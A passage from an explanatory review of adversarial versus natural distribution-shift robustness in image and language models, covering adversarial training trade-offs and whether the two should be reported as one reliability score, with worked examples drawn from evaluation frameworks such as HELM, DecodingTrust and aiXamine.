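- **Neighbouring video frames.** Adversarially trained models had 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness on two tests that use the worst frame from a short stretch of video. Such frames look almost the same to a person, so this is the natural shift most like a small perturbation. However, adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models ended up 8.5 and 0.7 points worse on these frames than the ordinary version.
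- **Sculptures, paintings and other renditions.** On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained model had 22.7 points of effective robustness and also beat its ordinary counterpart, by 5.7 points. Yi and colleagues gave ImageNet-R as an example of data too distant for their theorem, so something other than closeness to the training data must explain this gain.

Yi and colleagues' own image results look more positive because they used artificial corruptions. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures from 15.0% to 36.3%. But a program adds corruptions like blur and noise to existing images, and average accuracy on such corruptions poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24).

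Adversarial training can make a model perform worse on shifted images. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this by distinguishing *core* features, which determine the label, from *spurious* features, which only tend to accompany it. In bird photographs, for example, the bird's shape is a core feature and a water background is a spurious one.

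Suppose two linear models predict the label equally well. The first uses only shape, with a weight of 1, and the second uses shape and background, with a weight of ½ on each. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the first model's output by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to split the budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model, which will do worse than the first on photographs of water birds on land.

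With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change each feature by the full ε, so using the background has no such advantage. The problem then arises only if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core one, which makes the spurious feature harder to hide with a small perturbation.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image models on five datasets. These models relied more on backgrounds than ordinarily trained ones did, and the effect was stronger for ℓ2 training, as the theory predicts.

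The trade-off isn't inevitable. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed a similar setting in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* and found that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce a model's reliance on spurious features that are only moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation was very strong, the perturbations still helped if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. Their experiments used artificial data, so it's unclear how often real datasets meet these conditions.

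These results are consistent with Yi and colleagues' theorem. Swapping the background of a photograph changes thousands of pixels, so the new image is far outside the range the theorem covers. Adversarial training can therefore help with small natural changes and still hurt when a useful cue disappears.

Word overlap is one such cue in text. Wallace and colleagues' adversarial data contained fewer entailed pairs with high word overlap than ordinary data, but their models did no better on HANS. Comparing HANS scores after ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training would show more directly whether Moayeri and colleagues' argument applies to language models.

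### Large language models

There is little evidence that adversarial training helps large language models with natural shift. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents adversarial training as a way to improve out-of-distribution generalisation. Its example for language models is FreeLB, which perturbs word vectors during training and "improves generalization performance in most scenarios". But Yi and colleagues describe the FreeLB result as an improvement on in-distribution text, and FreeLB dates from the time of older, smaller models such as BERT and RoBERTa.

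Recent adversarial training mostly aims instead to stop models from complying with harmful requests. For example, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, a method for making models resist adversarial prompts. WARDEN perturbs the vectors that represent a prompt, as FreeLB does, and gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst.

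Zhang and colleagues call WARDEN "distributionally robust", meaning that it prepares a model for the worst reweighting of its training examples, within a set limit. This doesn't cover new sources of text, because reweighting can't add, for example, medical text to training data that contain none. Yi and colleagues' theorem does cover new examples, as long as they are close to the old ones.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests might improve its accuracy on ordinary text by making its internal representations more stable, or reduce it by making the model refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Researchers could detect such refusals with a medical dataset such as DDXPlus, but only if they count refusals separately from wrong diagnoses.

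Changing the prompt instead of the model hasn't solved the problem either, since the defences that Yang and colleagues tested usually raised one kind of accuracy and lowered the other.

A direct test would fine-tune several copies of one current open-weight model on the same task, some with adversarial training and some without. It would score each copy on clean text, new adversarial edits, and ordinary text from several new sources. Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest adding a third group, trained on more ordinary data with the same amount of compute as the adversarial group. Without that group, any improvement on shifted text might come only from the additional training.

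## Should the two be reported as one measure of reliability?

Reports on a model should give separate scores for adversarial robustness and natural-shift robustness. An average makes sense only if its weights were chosen for a particular use, because two models with the same average can suit very different jobs. There are still good reasons to see the two as related.

### The case for one notion

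Li and colleagues describe both kinds as *covariate shift*. The inputs come from a new distribution, but the rule that links an input to its correct label stays the same. With P₀ for the training distribution and P₁ for the test distribution:

P₀(x) ≠ P₁(x), but P₀(y | x) = P₁(y | x)

An edited film review is closer in distribution to the original film reviews than a complaint about a kettle is, but the same features can change in both cases. A paraphrasing attack may alter a review's writing style, as a move from fiction to Wikipedia does. Typos and new domains can both introduce words that the model has never seen.

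The two kinds of failure may also share a cause. *Robustness in Large Language Models* attributes both to spurious correlations in the training data. A model might learn, for instance, that "never" signals a contradiction. An attacker could exploit this by adding the word to a sentence, and the model could make the same mistake on ordinary text from a source where "never" is common.

Adversarial and natural-shift tests sometimes differ only in how the text was chosen. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025), which discusses both kinds of robustness under the heading "Robustness and Reliability", lists typos as natural perturbations. AdvGLUE also includes typos, but an algorithm picked them to fool a model.

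Another argument for a single measure is that people choosing a model usually want one answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark, defends single numbers as reductive but useful, comparing them to GDP and calorie counts.

### The case against

Two tests can both involve covariate shift without measuring the same ability, because the term covers any new source of text as long as the labelling rule stays the same. NewsQA and SearchQA both qualify, yet six models ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two. Attacks can also break the labelling rule by changing a text's correct label, as Li and colleagues warn.

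A general formula doesn't settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues define robustness through one objective, which adds up three terms for the worst allowed change to the input:

loss on the original + α · loss on the changed input + β · difference between the two results

The change can be an edit or a move to another distribution, so the formula covers both kinds of robustness. But a developer must still choose which changes to allow and the values of α and β. Zhang and colleagues review the two kinds separately, and for out-of-distribution inputs they also accept a refusal when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

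The most important difference between the two is whether someone is looking for failures. Natural-shift accuracy estimates how often errors happen in ordinary use, while an attack on the model estimates how hard it is to find an error on purpose. A customer whose review gets the wrong label won't keep rewriting it to cause another error, but a spammer will keep rewriting a message to get it past the filter, and can then send the version that works to thousands of people.

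Li and colleagues note that researchers usually report ordinary accuracy for natural shift, but report attack success rate and the number of queries when they attack a particular model. They would like one benchmark for all types of shift, and suggest using adversarial examples made for other models so that accuracy can be the measure throughout. That would make the scores easier to compare, but the test would no longer include a search for new failures. It would use a fixed adversarial set, and scores on such sets can largely reflect general capability, as ANLI scores seem to.

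Li and colleagues also argue that adversarial robustness may be a poor guide to performance in realistic use, since attacks can produce text that people would rarely write. They make exceptions for systems whose errors could be devastating, that face unforeseeable inputs, or that have determined attackers. For unforeseeable inputs, they cite a Facebook translation that turned "good morning" in Arabic into "attack it", which led police to arrest the user who had posted it. Rare failures can therefore matter even when nobody is trying to fool the system.

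The two problems also have different remedies, so a developer couldn't tell from a low combined score which data to collect. In question answering, training on more ordinary questions helped most with shifted text, while training on questions written to fool a model helped most with adversarial text.

### One property or a weighted index?

An average can be meaningful in two ways. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) distinguishes *reflective* models, in which an underlying property causes the scores, from *formative* models, in which the scores make up the quantity. Readings from two thermometers should rise together because both reflect the same temperature. A cost-of-living index is formative, and the rent and food prices it combines don't have to rise together.

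If "reliability" is one underlying property, adversarial robustness and natural-shift robustness should correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this convergent validity. The paper also requires discriminant validity, meaning that tests of one property should correlate more with each other than with tests of something else. If scores on two mathematics tests correlate no more with each other than with scores on history trivia, the mathematics tests may only measure general benchmark performance.

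Reporting the two kinds of robustness as one measure would require that they correlate and that general capability not fully explain the correlation. They do correlate in some of the data, for example at 0.75 across the 121 models in the 2026 edition of aiXamine. But nobody has shown that the correlation doesn't come entirely from general capability.

Suppose both tests do reflect one property equally well, and their scores are equally spread out. If the tests correlate at r, the property accounts for this share of the variance in their average:

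2r / (1 + r)

If the two scores correlate at r = 0.75, abilities that both tests measure account for 86% of the variation in models' average scores. At r = 0.52, the correlation for aiXamine's top 20 models, the share is 68% (own calculation). Almost a third of the variation in these models' averages would then come from noise or from abilities that only one test measures.

Two scores can't test the assumption that a single property underlies both, because such a property could explain any positive correlation between them. Three tests usually aren't enough either. With four tests, there are six correlations but only four unknowns (how strongly each test is linked to the property), so the data can contradict the assumption. Checking it therefore requires something like two adversarial tests and two natural-shift tests.

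The early 2023 comparison of ten models used two adversarial tests and two natural-shift tests. The scores didn't group by type of test, but this is weak evidence because most of the models scored near chance on ANLI, one of the adversarial tests.

A weighted index avoids this problem because its parts don't need to correlate, but whoever builds it has to justify the weights. It also needs an accurate name. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score can mislead if the benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests. "Half shifted accuracy, half adversarial accuracy" is a clearer label than "reliability".

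Giving the two scores equal weight may not give them equal influence on a ranking. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports both scores for eight models. The standard deviation of the shift scores was 1.9 times that of the adversarial scores (own calculation), so the shift scores would largely determine a ranking by the plain average. Among aiXamine's top 20 models, the adversarial scores vary more, so they would have more influence.

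### Two models with the same average

Two invented models show what an average can hide. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Shifted text | Under attack | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A shop that sorts customer reviews for its own use should choose A if nobody gains by fooling the classifier, because A would mislabel 10 reviews in every 100 and B would mislabel 30. Spammers try to fool a spam filter, so B may be the better choice there. Ranking the classifiers by their lower score instead of their average would favour B for both jobs, which is wrong for the shop.

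The weights can come from the intended use. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers, and let an error on one of those cost c times as much as an ordinary error. The expected cost of errors per 100 inputs is:

A: 10(1 − q) + 50qc

B: 30(1 − q) + 30qc

B costs less than A when qc is greater than 1 − q, where q is the share of emails that are attacks and c is the cost of a missed attack relative to an ordinary error. Equal weights are therefore right only when qc equals 1 − q. If 10% of emails are attacks, B is the better filter only if a missed attack costs more than nine times as much as an ordinary error. At 20 times the cost, A's errors cost 109 units and B's 87.

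This calculation treats q as fixed, but attackers may send more messages to a filter that they can fool. They can also try several versions of the same message. If each version had an independent chance of getting through, at least one of five would get past A 97% of the time and past B 83% of the time. B would then be better than A but still a poor defence. B's 70% would be much more reassuring if it already came from a search over many versions of each message.

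When the two scores are combined, the ranking of real models can depend on how each is weighted. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) gives DecodingTrust scores for Microsoft's Phi-3 models. Phi-3-small scored 61.5 on adversarial robustness and 70.6 on out-of-distribution robustness, while the larger Phi-3-medium scored 51.6 and 74.7. Phi-3-small has the higher unweighted average, 66.1 to 63.2, but Phi-3-medium scores higher if the adversarial score gets less than 29% of the weight (own calculation).

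The paper also says these metrics measure how consistently a model identifies inappropriate prompts. But DecodingTrust itself defines the adversarial score as accuracy on altered versions of the GLUE tasks, such as sentiment classification. Readers need to know what goes into each score before choosing weights.

### How evaluation frameworks handle the two

Some frameworks leave out one or both kinds of robustness, and those that include both score them separately. The most recent of the four below is from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases.

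| Framework | Natural shift | Adversarial text | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | No direct test | No direct test | One robustness score, for mild edits |
| DecodingTrust | Separate score | Separate score | None across its eight areas |
| aiXamine | Separate score | Separate score | An overall score in the 2026 edition, across all its safety and security areas |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Rephrased instructions, tool faults and format changes | No test | One reliability score, which leaves out safety |

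For practical reasons, HELM's "robustness" score measures neither natural-shift robustness nor adversarial robustness. Testing natural shift would have required labelled domains and information about each model's training data, and testing adversarial robustness would have required many queries to each model. HELM's developers instead made mild edits to each test item, such as common misspellings and changes in capitalisation, and scored each model on its worst result across the versions of that item. Adversarial tests also use worst-case scoring, but HELM's edits resemble the errors that ordinary users make.

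HELM's developers also doubt that any single way of combining results could suit everyone, and report a table of scenarios and metrics for each model. But HELM also ranks models. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes the ranking as a mean win rate, based on how often a model beats the others across 16 core scenarios. A similar ranking for robustness would hide even more than an average, because it would ignore the size of each win. A model that beat its rival by 1 point on shifted text and lost to it by 40 under attack would tie with it.

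DecodingTrust and aiXamine keep the two scores apart, but each score is itself an average. DecodingTrust's shift score gives equal weight to four parts: restyled text, questions about recent events, and two tests in which the prompt's worked examples have an unusual style or come from another domain. The part on recent events uses this formula:

reliability = refusal rate + (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on the questions it answers

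Refusals count as correct on questions about events after training, so a model that refuses 60% of them and gets half of the rest right scores 80%, and one that refuses them all scores 100%. Admitting ignorance may be the best response to such questions, but it is a different skill from classifying a review from a new website. A high shift score could therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse.

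The adversarial scores also depend on weighting. DecodingTrust weights each task by its number of examples. aiXamine gives AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ equal weight, so each item in the much smaller AdvGLUE counts about 66 times as much as an AdvGLUE++ item (own calculation). Pooling all the items would reduce AdvGLUE's weight from 50% to 1.5%.

Deniz and colleagues justify aiXamine's separate scores by pointing out that a customer-service chatbot and a healthcare system carry different risks. Their labels can still mislead, because they describe AdvGLUE's items as jailbreak prompts even though some are film reviews with typos and contain no harmful request.

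Rabanser and colleagues study only natural variation and accidental faults, so even a perfect reliability score wouldn't show that an agent resists attacks. For each of three kinds of disturbance, they divide the agent's accuracy under that disturbance by its normal accuracy and cap the ratio at 1. The average of the three ratios is the robustness score. The overall reliability score is the average of robustness, consistency between runs, and predictability, which measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

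Each kind of disturbance therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score. If rephrased instructions halved an agent's accuracy, that score would fall by less than 6 points out of 100 (own calculation). In tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, most agents coped well with tool faults and format changes but differed much more in how well they handled rephrasing. Averaging the three ratios makes that difference harder to see.

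The overall score is best understood as a weighted index. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, so the components don't all improve with size. They call equal weighting a default and encourage users to choose other weights or look at individual metrics.

They keep safety out of the average because rare disasters would disappear in it, such as those of an agent that causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time. The same applies to adversarial robustness, since an attacker can search for the cases that cause harm and repeat them. But a separate score doesn't fully solve the problem. Their safety score multiplies how often violations happen by how severe they are, so an agent with the most severe violations in 1% of tasks gets 99%, and so does one with minor violations in 4% of tasks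 (own calculation).

### What a report should show

A useful report can still be short. The table below adds invented results to the example of models A and B. Each test has 1,000 items, and the margins are 95% intervals.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 94% ± 1.5 | 78% ± 2.6 |
| Ordinary text from five new sources | 90% ± 1.9 | 70% ± 2.8 |
| Fixed adversarial set, built to fool RoBERTa | 68% ± 2.9 | 72% ± 2.8 |
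| Attack on the model itself, up to 500 queries per item | 50% ± 3.1 | 70% ± 2.8 |

Clean accuracy, in the first row, is the baseline for measuring how much each model loses. A loses 4 points on shifted text and 44 under direct attack, while B loses 8 on each. Without that baseline, a reader couldn't tell whether B scored 70% on both because it is fragile or because it was weaker to begin with.

The last two rows show why a report should say where its adversarial examples came from. The models' scores on the fixed set are too close to rank with confidence, but a direct attack reveals a 20-point gap. For a fixed set, the report should name the surrogate models, because using them to select the examples puts them at a disadvantage. For a direct attack, it should describe the allowed edits and the number of queries, since a longer search can find more failures.

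Every score should be reported with a margin of error. Averaging the two scores from the original example would give 70% ± 1.8 for A and 70% ± 2.0 for B, which looks precise but hides the important difference between A and B. These margins reflect only the choice of test items. Retraining a model or rewording its instructions can change the results further, so a report should include repeated runs where possible.

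A small difference can be statistically significant without being important. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes reporting both how much a model's responses shift when the input is changed and whether that shift is statistically significant.

The natural-shift score also needs a breakdown by source. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) examined HELM's results on MMLU and found that in some pairs of models, the one with the higher average scored lower on more than 40% of the tasks. Likewise, A's 90% on shifted text could mean 90% on each of the five sources, or 98% on four and 58% on the fifth. In the second case, if B scored 70% on the fifth source, B would be the better choice for a shop whose reviews resemble that source.
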